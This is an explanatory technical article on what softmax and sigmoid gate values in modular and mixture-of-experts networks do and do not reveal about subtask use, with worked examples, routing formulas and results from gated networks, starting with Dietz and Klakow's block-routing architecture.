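# Reading subtask use from softmax and sigmoid gates in modular networks

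## Modules, gates and what it means to track a subtask

A modular neural network contains separate components, called modules, each with its own parameters. Small learned units called gates set how much each module contributes to the result for a given input. The most widely used modular networks are mixture-of-experts language models, where the modules are called experts and only a few of them run on each word. Anyone who runs such a network can record its gate values, and researchers often treat them as a guide to what the network is doing.

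In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) built a network that uses gates to move blocks of data around, and trained it on small test tasks. They noticed that the softmax and sigmoid activations controlling the routing "correlate with the use of different subtasks". (Softmax and sigmoid are functions that turn raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1.) Dietz and Klakow compared this to inspecting Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by highlighting the words that receive the most attention.

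It would be convenient if they were right, because the alternative takes a lot of work. A neuron in an ordinary, fully connected network has no assigned job and "can mean anything", as Dietz and Klakow put it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes what it takes to tie a neuron to the concept "blue". The neuron has to respond strongly to the word "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, and changing its activation has to push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail the first condition because they respond to several unrelated concepts.

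It is unclear how far ordinary networks have separate parts for different subtasks. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, thought that they could in theory but do not in practice. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that ordinary networks do use partly separate weights for different operations, but finding those weights required a purpose-built search.

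A gate, by contrast, is designed to set whether and how strongly something gets used. This makes it easier to interpret, but only to a limited extent, because the design doesn't determine which subtask the gate serves. A gate value of 0.9 on the third module means that the network multiplies that module's output by 0.9. Nothing in the design assigns the third module a recognisable subtask, such as multiplying numbers or closing brackets.

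### The parts of a gated network

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) divides a modular network into three parts: modules that do the computing, a routing function that controls the flow of information to them, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. The word "module" can mislead because Csordás and colleagues instead define a module by its function, as whatever subset of weights turns out to be responsible for a subtask. In a gated network, the designers mark off the modules before training, and whether a module ends up with a job of its own is an open question.

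The router is the learned function that computes the gate values. In the simplest case it multiplies its input by a learned matrix, which gives one raw score per module, the logit. It then applies softmax, which makes the gate values add up to one, or a sigmoid, which treats each logit on its own. The layer's output is a gated sum, which Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote in essentially this form:

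$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $E_i(x)$ is the output of module $i$, $g_i(x)$ is that module's gate value, and $n$ is the number of modules. If two modules have logits 3 and 0, softmax gives the first a gate value of $e^3/(e^3+e^0) \approx 0.95$ and the second about 0.05, so $y$ is about 95% of the first module's output plus 5% of the second's. Some of Dietz and Klakow's gates weight blocks of data instead of module outputs. For those gates, the same formula applies with $E_i(x)$ as the $i$-th block.

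A module with a high gate value can still contribute little, because the gate multiplies the module's output, which may be close to zero. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make this point in *The Expert Strikes Back* about experts selected to process a word. They therefore measure an expert's activity as $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$, the gate value times the length of the output vector.

Evaluating every term of the sum takes a lot of computation when a network has hundreds or thousands of modules. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ modules with the highest logits and sets all other gate values to zero. A module with a gate value of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the computer can skip it. Large language models use experts mainly for this reduction in computation.

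Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, because an expert that gets more inputs trains faster, improves, and so gets more inputs still. Rosenbaum and colleagues discuss the same failure as "module collapse". The usual remedy is load balancing, a training pressure that spreads inputs evenly over the experts. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that grows as the experts' total gate values become more unequal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines a similar penalty with a newer method. Its model adds an adjustable bias to each expert's logit when it selects the top $k$, then computes the sigmoid gate values from the logits without the bias. Under either method, an expert may run on a word partly because load balancing steered inputs to it, so its selection may not reflect only what the word requires.

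In a language model these parts sit inside every layer or most of them. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents each token by a vector called the hidden state. A standard layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward sublayer with a router and a set of experts:

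```
hidden state of one token
   ↓
attention sublayer: adds information from earlier tokens
   ↓
   ├─ router: one logit per expert → top k → gate values
   ├─ k selected experts: each output × its gate value → sum
   └─ bypass: the hidden state itself, unchanged
   ↓
bypass + sum = new hidden state → next layer
```

Information can bypass the experts and still reach the model's output, because experts only add to a hidden state that is passed on regardless. Some models also include shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router computes. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) presents a model that has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with 8 active per token, and uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters at a time. The main model studied in *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects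 8 per layer. Each token therefore passes through 384 selected experts, which gives a lot of gate values to read by eye, but far fewer than the model's neurons.

### Adding or multiplying two digits

A much smaller case is enough to show what a gate reading can and cannot establish. Dietz and Klakow trained networks to add or multiply two single digits, depending on an indicator in the input, and to return the last digit of the result. They adapted the task from Csordás and colleagues, who used two-digit numbers and kept the last two digits. Given 7 and 8, the network should return 5 for addition (15) and 6 for multiplication (56). With 100 ordered pairs of digits and two operations, there are only 200 possible inputs, so all of them can be tested.

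A subtask is one of the distinct operations or kinds of input into which a task can be divided. Here, the subtasks are addition and multiplication. Subtasks have to be defined independently of the gates. If a researcher grouped the inputs by which module ran and called the groups subtasks, modules and subtasks would match perfectly by definition, so the match would not be evidence that the gates track subtasks. In the arithmetic task, the indicator provides an independent definition. Ordinary text has no indicator, so researchers who study language models have to supply the labels themselves.

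Now suppose that the network has one gated layer with two modules. After training, the first module's gate value averages 0.95 when the indicator specifies addition and 0.05 when it specifies multiplication. Most people would call the first module "the adder". That name packs together three claims:

1. Gate values differ between subtasks.
2. The selected module performs the subtask.
3. The model's output depends on that module doing so.

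Observation is enough to support the claim that gate values differ between operations. The researcher runs all 200 inputs, records the gate values and averages them by operation. The cleanest comparison keeps the digits fixed and flips the indicator, because otherwise a gate that responds to the digits could be mistaken for one that responds to the operation. This could easily happen in practice. In each stage of Dietz and Klakow's training, one of the two operations appeared only with one digit from 0 to 4 and the other digit from 5 to 9, so the digits carried some information about the operation.

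Even a clear difference is modest evidence, because the router receives the indicator as part of its input. A router that only copies the indicator will produce gate values that match the subtasks perfectly, even if its computation has nothing to do with arithmetic.

The same kind of evidence exists for a language model. *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) compares the experts that run on separate steps of written-out mathematical reasoning. The highest overlap it found was 0.947, where 1 would mean identical sets of experts, between two division steps from unrelated problems. Steps that perform different operations overlap substantially less. However, the steps were labelled using keywords in the text, and one closely matched pair consists of two steps that both say to divide both sides by *c* to solve for *x*. The router may therefore be responding to either the operation or the wording.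 The result shows only that gate readings differ between the labelled groups.

Gate values contain no information about what happens inside a module, so checking whether the selected module performs the subtask requires examining its output. For the supposed adder, this means running it on all 100 pairs of digits and testing whether a simple decoder can recover the last digit of the sum from the output. The decoder has to be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could do the addition itself, which would make a module that merely passed the two digits along look like an adder.

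Csordás and colleagues offer a stricter test, designed for ordinary networks that have no marked-off modules. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that deletes as many weights as possible while the network still adds correctly. They then ask the masked network to multiply. A feed-forward network tended to add regardless of the indicator, as one would hope if the remaining weights do only addition. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

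A module might add correctly and still not matter if the rest of the network can get the answer without it. To show that the output depends on the module, the researcher must keep the digits and the indicator fixed, switch off the module or force the other one to run, and check the network's answer. Suppose the indicator specifies addition, the digits are 7 and 8, and the researcher forces the second module to run instead of the first. If the answer stays at 5, the network did not need its adder for this input. An answer of 6 is strong evidence that the second module multiplies and that the output follows it. An answer of 3 is harder to interpret, because the intervention has broken something without revealing what the module normally does. Four of the 100 pairs (0 and 0, 2 and 2, and 4 and 8 in either order) are no use for this test because their sum and product end in the same digit.

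Experimenters worry more about breaking something when they intervene on large models, so they need a comparison. Athmaram and colleagues add a constant to the logit of a chosen expert, which brings it into the selected set, and then do the same for an expert picked at random. Only a difference between the two results counts as an effect of the chosen expert.

Good overall performance cannot replace any of this. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) raises the possibility that mixture-of-experts systems perform better for reasons other than specialisation, such as being easier to train. If a network answers all 200 questions correctly, we know that it can add and multiply, but not where in the network it does each.

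### Why matching gates do not show dependence

It is tempting to slide from the first claim to the third, on the grounds that a network would hardly switch modules for no reason. But it can. Suppose that both modules have learned the whole task, so that each one reads the indicator and returns the right digit for either operation. Then $E_1(x) = E_2(x) = E(x)$, and since the softmax gate values add up to one,

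$$y = g_1(x)\,E(x) + g_2(x)\,E(x) = E(x).$$

The gate values can swing between 0.95 and 0.05 exactly in step with the indicator, and the module with the higher value can perform the requested operation, yet forcing the other module can still change nothing. Load balancing does not rule this out, because two identical modules that each take half of the inputs are perfectly balanced. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* that correct answers and perfectly matching routes are possible even with experts that contribute nothing.

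Subtasks can also depend on different modules when the gate values don't differ. Suppose both gate values are always 0.5. The first module returns the sum when the indicator specifies addition and zero otherwise, the second does the same for the product when it specifies multiplication, and the next layer doubles its input. Every addition depends on the first module and every multiplication on the second, even though the gate values are the same for all 200 inputs. Someone who looked only at the gates would wrongly conclude that both modules contribute to both subtasks.

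## How to read softmax and sigmoid gate values

What a gate value of 0.67 means depends on the function that produced it. Suppose a router computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three modules. The two functions turn them into gate values as follows:

$$\text{softmax: } g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid: } g_i = \sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of module $i$. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50.

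### Relative and absolute values

Softmax gate values depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by $e^5$, which cancels, so the gate values stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because of this shift invariance, a reader can't tell from softmax gates whether the logits were all high or all low.

Shift invariance can also hide what inputs have in common. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) consider a simplified model in which every hidden state consists of a shared component plus a part of its own. They prove that, for small logits, a load-balancing penalty pushes the router towards responding to the shared component by adding the same amount to every logit. Such a shift changes neither the softmax output nor the top-k selection, so the shared component then does not affect the gate values.

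Each softmax gate value also depends on the other gates' logits. If the third logit rises from 0 to 3, the first gate value falls from 0.67 to 0.24, although its own logit is still 2. Someone who plotted only the first gate might conclude that the first module suited this input less well. The ratio of the first gate value to the second stays at $e^{z_1-z_2}$, about 2.72 here, whatever the third logit is.

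With two modules, the first softmax gate is $\sigma(z_1-z_2)$. A value of 0.95 for the supposed adder could therefore come from logits of 3 and 0, or from 0 and −3. If that value rises whenever the indicator specifies addition, it may be because the other module's logit falls.

A sigmoid gate with a logit of 2 has a value of 0.88 whatever the other logits are. All the gates can be high at once, or all close to zero, and adding 5 to the three logits raises every value above 0.99. A low value is therefore informative by itself, unlike a low softmax value. But the gates are independent only in the formula, since all the logits come from the same hidden state and training adjusts them together. The values also don't share a natural scale across modules. Doubling a module's output and halving its gate value leaves the product unchanged, so a module with a gate of 0.4 isn't necessarily half as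 relevant as one with 0.8.

The two functions also have different neutral points. When all logits are equal, softmax gives each of $n$ modules $1/n$. With 128 modules, an even share is about 0.008, so a softmax value of 0.05 is more than six times that. A sigmoid with a logit of zero gives 0.5 for any number of modules.

### What selection and renormalisation remove

In most mixture-of-experts models, the router's scores go through top-k selection before they weight anything. Many models then renormalise, which means dividing the remaining values by their sum so that they add up to one. For the same three logits and $k=2$:

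| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax over all experts | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After top-2 selection | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| After renormalisation | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| After top-2 selection | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0 |
| After renormalisation | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

Implementations differ in whether they apply softmax before or after selecting experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that selects the top $k$ first and applies softmax only to their logits. The router in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2025) applies softmax to all experts, selects, and renormalises. With softmax, both orders give the same final weights, because the sum over all experts cancels during renormalisation.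 An unselected expert's logit therefore affects the final weights only if it rises far enough for the expert to be selected. Without renormalisation, it affects them even when the expert is not selected, as *Raven* (2026) notes in comparing softmax and sigmoid routers for memory slots.

Renormalisation discards information about how concentrated the scores were. In the table, the top two experts account for 0.91 of the softmax total. In a layer with 128 experts, their values could be a tenth as large, with the rest spread over the other 126, and they would still renormalise to 0.73 and 0.27. With $k=1$, the renormalised weight is always 1, so it indicates only which expert ran.

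Renormalising sigmoid gates brings back the competition that the sigmoid avoids. Large language models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose gating Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *On DeepSeekMoE*, often use this combination. Unlike softmax weights, the resulting weights change when all the logits shift by the same amount. Adding 5 to all three logits moves the top two weights from 0.55 and 0.45 to almost exactly 0.50 each. Subtracting 10 instead gives 0.73 and 0.27, the softmax weights, because $\sigma(z)$ is close to $e^z$ when $z$ is very negative. Nearly equal weights in such a model can mean that the selected logits are close together or that they are all large.

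The logits, the scores of all experts before selection, the set of selected experts, and the final weights are therefore all worth saving. Researchers often save less. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) looks for the experts that a model needs to recall a fact. It uses the final weights, with zeros for unselected experts, and averages them over all the tokens of a question and its answer. This suits its purpose, since an expert that doesn't run cannot have supplied the fact. But the average is zero both for an expert that narrowly misses selection on every token and for one that always scores far too low to be selected.

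Averaging also combines how often an expert runs with how much weight it gets when it runs. An expert with a mean of 0.02 could run on 20% of tokens with a weight of 0.1, or on 5% of tokens with a weight of 0.4. Reporting frequency and weight separately distinguishes these cases.

### Biases that change the selection but not the weights

The selected experts are not always the ones with the highest scores. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the balancing method that DeepSeek-V3 later adopted. Like the Beam model, it uses a selection bias, but it adds each expert's bias $b_i$ to the expert's sigmoid score $s_i$ instead of the logit. The router selects experts by $s_i+b_i$ and weights their outputs by $s_i$. After each training batch, $b_i$ goes down by a small fixed amount (0.001 in the main experiments) if the expert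 received more tokens than average, and up by the same amount if it received fewer.

If the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 and the biases have reached 0, −0.15 and +0.10, the biased scores are 0.88, 0.58 and 0.60. The first and third experts therefore run, and renormalising their original scores gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36. A plot of selected experts shows the third but not the second, although the second has a much higher sigmoid score.

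Such a plot is most misleading about how popular each expert is overall. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested the bias in a model with 1 billion parameters. The busiest expert in a layer received on average 4% more tokens than an even share, compared with 72% more under a conventional balancing penalty. The bias is meant to make the bars nearly equal in height, so nearly equal bars don't show that the experts are equally useful.

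Differences between subtasks are harder to distort. After training, the bias is the same for every token, so it cannot by itself make an expert run more on addition than on multiplication. But it does change the score the expert needs to be selected, which affects whether a difference in scores shows up in how often the expert runs. Suppose the third expert scores 0.50 on addition and 0.45 on multiplication, and it needs a biased score above 0.58 to be selected. With its bias of 0.10, it runs on every addition and no multiplication, which looks like perfect specialisation even though the scores differ by only 0.05. Without the bias, it would run on neither. During training the biases keep changing, so the selection can also differ between two checkpoints even if the router's weights are the same.

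A simple check is to repeat the top-k selection without the biases and count how often the result differs. One has to look at the particular model's formula first. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) adds the same kind of bias when selecting attention heads and does not renormalise the selected scores. *Each Rank Could be an Expert* (2025), a method for adapting existing models to several tasks, puts the bias inside the softmax, where it also changes the weights. A bias of 0.7 there roughly doubles an expert's weight relative to the other selected experts.

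*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose first few mixture-of-experts layers choose experts by a fixed hash function of the token's ID rather than by learned scores. A plot of the experts selected in those layers can therefore only show which tokens occurred in the text.

### From gate value to contribution

An expert's contribution depends on the length of its output vector as well as its final gate weight. A gate of 0.7 on an output of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.7, while a gate of 0.3 on an output of length 5 adds one of length 1.5, more than twice as long. Herbst and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gate value by the output's length. The multiplication has to happen for each token before any averaging, because an expert may produce its longest outputs on the tokens where its gate is high.

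The length of a contribution is still an imperfect guide to its effect. Suppose the two outputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, so that the weighted sum is $(0.7, 1.5)$. If the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the expert with the shorter contribution accounts for the whole effect. Contributions can also cancel, as when two experts have equal weights and opposite outputs. Measuring a contribution's effect requires an experiment that varies the expert's weight and measures the change in the model's answer.

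Shared experts are easy to overlook because they have no gate and so don't appear in the gate record. The layer usually adds their full output, as if their gate value were fixed at 1. If eight routed experts split a total weight of 1, each gets 0.125 on average. If all outputs have equal length, one shared expert then adds eight times as much as an average routed expert.

Designers include shared experts to hold knowledge that many kinds of input need, so that the routed experts can specialise. The gates may therefore not show a subtask that a shared expert handles. Logging the length of the shared output alongside the routed contributions at least shows how much of the layer's output the gates don't account for.

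### Gates stuck near 0 or 1, and gates that make a discrete choice

A gate close to 0 or 1 looks like a clear reading. It may also be a gate that training can hardly move any more. The slope of the sigmoid is

$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr),$$

which is 0.25 at a logit of 0, about 0.10 at 2, and only 0.0025 at 6. Training changes a logit in proportion to this slope, so at a logit of 6 the gate gets about 1% of the signal that it would get at 0, other things being equal. This is the vanishing-gradient problem, and a gate in this state is saturated. A softmax gate has the same slope, $g_i(1-g_i)$, with respect to its own logit.

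A saturated gate may preserve a choice from early in training, even if another module could now do the job better. Saturated values also hide differences between logits. For example, sigmoid logits of 6 and 10 give gate values of 0.998 and 1.000, which look the same on a heat map.

Some gates output exactly 0 or 1 by design. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to each logit, picks the module with the highest total, and gives it a gate value of 1 and all others 0. The noise is distributed so that each module's chance of being picked equals its softmax value. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first module is picked in about 67% of draws. Since a hard choice has no useful gradient, training uses the gradient of the smooth softmax instead. You can't tell much from a recorded 1 about how far apart the logits were. Logits of 0.1 and 0 give the first module a gate value of 1 in about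 52% of draws, and any one of those draws looks the same as a 1 produced by logits of 10 and 0. Telling these cases apart requires the logits or many repeated draws.

Dietz and Klakow trained a variant of their network with these discrete gates because ordinary softmax can average two blocks of data. Averaging helps with addition and multiplication because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. Two softmax gates at 0.5 may therefore reflect an equal mixture that the computation needs rather than a failure to separate two subtasks.

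### Which function trains better, and which is easier to interpret

Designers have chosen between softmax and sigmoid routers mainly by how well the models train. Sigma-MoE, a mixture-of-experts design from 2023, used sigmoid scores. Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo later gave a theoretical argument for sigmoid gating in *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024). They assume that a mixture of experts generated the data, and they fit another mixture with more experts than necessary. They show that, for common types of expert, sigmoid gating needs less data than softmax gating to recover the original experts.

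Nguyen, Doan and colleagues extended the analysis to renormalised sigmoid gates. For small feed-forward experts, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ examples with softmax and $\epsilon^{-2}$ with the sigmoid. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 examples with softmax and 100 with the sigmoid.

The difference is connected to what surplus experts can do. Under softmax, two of them can share the weight of one original expert exactly, since

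$$e^{a x+b} + e^{a x+c} = e^{a x}\,(e^b+e^c),$$

which is again a single exponential in $x$. Two sigmoids add up to a third one for every input only if they don't vary with the input. This matters to someone reading gates as well: two duplicate experts under a softmax router can split a job in any fixed proportion without changing the output, and the gate of either one then understates how much the network uses that computation.

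When the surplus sigmoid gates vary with the input, which Nguyen, Doan and colleagues consider the realistic case, the fitted model cannot match the original exactly. The faster rate then describes how quickly training finds the best available approximation. When an exact match is possible, they find no clear advantage for the sigmoid.

Simulations fit the general direction. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026) reports classification simulations in which, with three fitted experts, the error shrinks as $n^{-0.49}$ under sigmoid gating and $n^{-0.30}$ under softmax, where $n$ is the number of examples. Ten times as much data thus divides the error by about 3.1 under sigmoid gating and 2.0 under softmax.

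The sigmoid's advantage in language models is small and not entirely consistent. At 1 billion parameters, Wang, Gao and colleagues obtained a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 9.50 with sigmoid gates and 9.60 with softmax, with selection biases in both cases. Nguyen, Doan and colleagues compared average scores on nine language tasks. In models with 158 million parameters and shared experts, softmax scored 44.66% and the sigmoid 44.42%; without shared experts, the sigmoid was ahead, 44.30% to 44.18%. *Finedeep* (2025) reports better perplexity and benchmark results with sigmoid scores and attributes them to reduced competition between experts. *Raven* also reports that the sigmoid did better on most tasks.

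Nguyen, Doan and colleagues also found that, during training, sigmoid routers settled on their final choice of experts sooner than softmax routers, changed fewer choices between checkpoints, and used the experts more evenly in later layers. Gate readings taken before the end of training should therefore stay valid for longer with a sigmoid router. But a router can settle early on choices unrelated to any recognisable subtask.

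Current large models use different gate functions. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses softmax, while *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) lists sigmoid gates for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the sigmoid with $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^z)}$, which has no upper limit, so the raw scores can't be read as fractions. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give scores of 1.46, 1.15 and 0.83.

No published study appears to compare softmax and sigmoid routers for interpretability. Bandarkar and colleagues applied the same method to a softmax model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a sigmoid model, GLM-4.5-Air, but these also differ in size and in whether they have a shared expert, so any difference between the results could come from those features. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matched models, but varied how the router computes its logits before softmax. A standard linear router and one based on cosine similarity scored nearly the same on two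 measures of how coherent each expert's tokens were in meaning (0.250 against 0.232, and 0.361 against 0.362). They concluded that the training recipe mattered more than the routing function. This is some indirect evidence that swapping softmax for a sigmoid would have a modest effect.

A direct test would train two models that differ only in the gate function, then compare how well their selected experts match known subtasks. Comparing raw gate values would be unfair because softmax and sigmoid gates have different neutral points. Falke and colleagues have a suitable set-up, a small model trained on eight languages in different scripts. They have so far used it to compare load-balancing methods.

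## Small networks whose gates can be read one by one

In a network with only a few gates, one can look at each gate's value for each kind of input, so there is no need to average or rank the values. Researchers have built such networks since the early 1990s, often for tasks where they already knew a good way to divide the work.

### Early networks with a known division of labour

In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and Barto tested a gated network on two tasks that use the same pictures. Each picture shows one of nine objects at one of nine positions on a small simulated retina. The "what" task is to identify the object, and the "where" task is to identify its position. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan applied a later version with softmax gates to the same tasks.

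That version had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. An expert without hidden units can only solve tasks that a weighted sum of the pixels can solve. The "where" task is one of these for the pictures used here, so the sensible division gives "where" to the smallest expert and "what" to one of the others. Jacobs and Jordan report that training always ended in this division.

The router received only a task indicator, not the picture. It could therefore produce only two sets of gate values, three numbers for "what" and three for "where", and any difference between them would match the subtasks perfectly. The more interesting result is that "where" always went to the expert whose structure suited it, since the indicator contains no information about the experts. Jacobs and Jordan don't report the gate values or the number of runs.

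The division comes from competition during training. For each example, the training procedure computes how much credit each expert deserves:

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\,e^{-\lVert y^*-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_j g_j\,e^{-\lVert y^*-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $y_i$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i$ is its gate value, and $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly credit falls with error. Training moves each gate value towards the credit $h_i$ and corrects each expert in proportion to $h_i$. Suppose two experts both have gate values of 0.5, their squared errors are 1 and 3, and $\sigma_i=1$. Their credits are 0.73 and 0.27. The better expert gets a higher gate value and also learns more from the example, so its lead tends to grow. This favours one expert per input, but it doesn't determine whether the same expert ends up with both subtasks.

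In a second experiment, Jacobs and Jordan trained six experts to steer a simulated robot arm with payloads of different masses. The router received each payload's label, such as A or B, but not its mass. After training, different experts controlled the arm for light, medium and heavy payloads. This is better evidence than the "what" and "where" gates provide, because the router could not have grouped the payloads by mass just by copying its input. It had to learn the grouping from how the payloads affected the arm.

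In *Modularity in a Connectionist Model of Morphology Acquisition* (1994), Gasser used gates that received no input. The model received words of an artificial language one sound at a time and had to identify the root and the inflections, such as a tense ending. It had one gate for each combination of module and output task. Each gate learned only a bias, so its value was the same for every word. With two modules and three tasks (the root and two affixes), six numbers describe the whole allocation of tasks to modules.

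Gasser first tried each possible allocation with fixed connections. Root identification worked best when the root had one module to itself and the two affixes shared the other. When the gates had to learn the allocation, all three allocations came up about equally often. Gasser attributed this to the affixes being much easier to learn, which meant that both modules had already adapted to them before either adapted to the root.

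Gasser then trained only the root for the first 80 passes through the data, and added the affixes afterwards. The result depended on where the affixes stood in the word:

| Affixes | Networks in which the affixes shared a module |
|---|---|
| Two suffixes | 20 of 20 |
| A prefix and a suffix | 12 of 20 |
| Two prefixes | 0 of 20 |

With two prefixes, the root shared its module with the first prefix in all 20 networks. The root already had a module when the affixes were introduced, so the outcome depended on which allocation suited the affixes, and for two prefixes the allocation made little difference. The gates therefore differed from the best known division because the networks had learned a different one, which depended partly on the order of training, and not because the gates were misread.

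Gasser also reports that networks with one inflection consistently used separate modules for the root and the inflection. This result is less impressive because the training objective penalised giving all the tasks to one module.

### A network that routes blocks of data

The gates in those networks weight modules. Dietz and Klakow added gates that weight pieces of data. These gates are easier to interpret when one knows what each piece contains. Dietz and Klakow wanted to improve compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine familiar parts in new ways. They suspected that ordinary networks are bad at this because they cannot easily move information without changing it.

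Their network divides the neurons of each layer into blocks of equal size. In the arithmetic tasks, every digit has its own block of ten neurons and is written in a one-hot code, so the digit 3 sets the neuron for 3 to one and the other nine to zero. Another block holds the task indicator.

Each layer has two parts. The first, the Multiplexer, builds every new block as a weighted average of the input blocks. The second, the FNNR (a feed-forward network with gated residual connections), either keeps such a block or replaces it:

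$$B_j=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_{ij}\,A_i \qquad\qquad C_j=(1-g_j)\,B_j+g_j\,F_j$$

$A_1$ to $A_M$ are the input blocks, and $B_j$ is the $j$-th block that the Multiplexer produces. The weights $w_{ij}$ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1 for each $j$. If $w_{ij}$ is 1, $B_j$ is an exact copy of $A_i$. A small feed-forward network computes a new block, $F_j$. An FNNR gate $g_j$ of 0 keeps $B_j$ unchanged, a gate of 1 replaces it with $F_j$, and values in between mix the two.

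The network recomputes all these values for each input. The Multiplexer's weights depend on all the input blocks, including the indicator. The FNNR reads the Multiplexer's output blocks and also the original blocks $A_1$ to $A_M$. Dietz and Klakow stack several such layers and call the result an SMFR (a stack of Multiplexers and feed-forward networks with gated residual connections).

The gates saturated when this network was first trained. Some logits kept growing long after the gate had reached 0 or 1 and its gradient had vanished. Dietz and Klakow traced this to the neurons that produce the logits, which also help produce data and so receive training signals unrelated to routing. Dietz and Klakow added a clamping loss that pulls a logit back whenever its absolute value exceeds 20.

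The clamp barely affects the gate's value, since a sigmoid with a logit of 20 is only about two billionths short of 1. But the diagnosis matters for interpretation because it means a gate can drift to an extreme value for reasons unrelated to the subtask. Dietz and Klakow added the penalty while working on a larger experiment and suspect that many of the small tasks didn't need it.

### Four tasks and their results

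Dietz and Klakow used the addition and multiplication task to measure how much a network forgets. They first trained networks on all digit pairs for one operation and a restricted set for the other, then swapped which operation was restricted. They tested the networks on the examples left out of the second stage. When the swap came at 100% training accuracy, ordinary feed-forward networks got 35% of these examples right after 2,000 further steps, and SMFRs got 43%. When it came at 70% accuracy, the figures were 3% and 14%. Dietz and Klakow describe no gate readings for this task, so their remark that gates correlate with subtasks must be based on the other three tasks.

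In the double-addition task, the network receives two pairs of digits and an indicator of which pair to add, and has to return the last digit of the sum. During training, the first pair could be any two digits, but the second always combined one digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. The test used second pairs that did not fit this pattern. A network that applies the same addition procedure to both pairs should get these right.

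Ordinary networks of every size scored 0% on these pairs, below the 10% expected from guessing, because of how the digits were restricted. For example, if a 3 in the second pair appears only with digits from 5 to 9 during training, the answer is always 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. When that 3 is paired with a digit from 0 to 4, the right answer is 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, none of which the network has ever had to give for that 3.

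SMFRs averaged 20.5%, but in 25 of 240 trials the network was right on every test pair. Most of these trials reached perfect accuracy almost immediately, and none later fell below it. Of the 12 trials with softmax weights, two layers and at least eight blocks between the layers, 9 were perfect.

The algorithmic task has five variables and repeatedly applies a rule that leaves A, B, C and D unchanged and sets E to A + 1 if C is greater than D, and to B + 1 otherwise. Five versions of the rule assign these roles to different variables. The networks trained only on two applications of the rule. Dietz and Klakow then tested them on 4, 6 and 8 applications, and on odd numbers from 1 to 9. The odd numbers are the harder test because a network could do part of the work in the first step, store the result in its own format and finish in the second step, which would work for any even number of applications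 but fail for odd ones.

The last task uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Dietz and Klakow cut each image into four strips and rearranged them in one of eight orders. For the four orders used in the test, one of the ten digits was missing from the training data. The efficient solution is to restore the original order of the strips and then recognise the digit the same way every time.

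| Task and test | Ordinary network | Transformer | SMFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double addition, new second pairs | 0% | not tested | 20.5% |
| Algorithm, 4, 6 and 8 steps | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps | 18.7% | 9.9% | 100% |
| Rearranged images, 25,000 training steps | 94.9% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Rearranged images, 250,000 training steps | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.5% |

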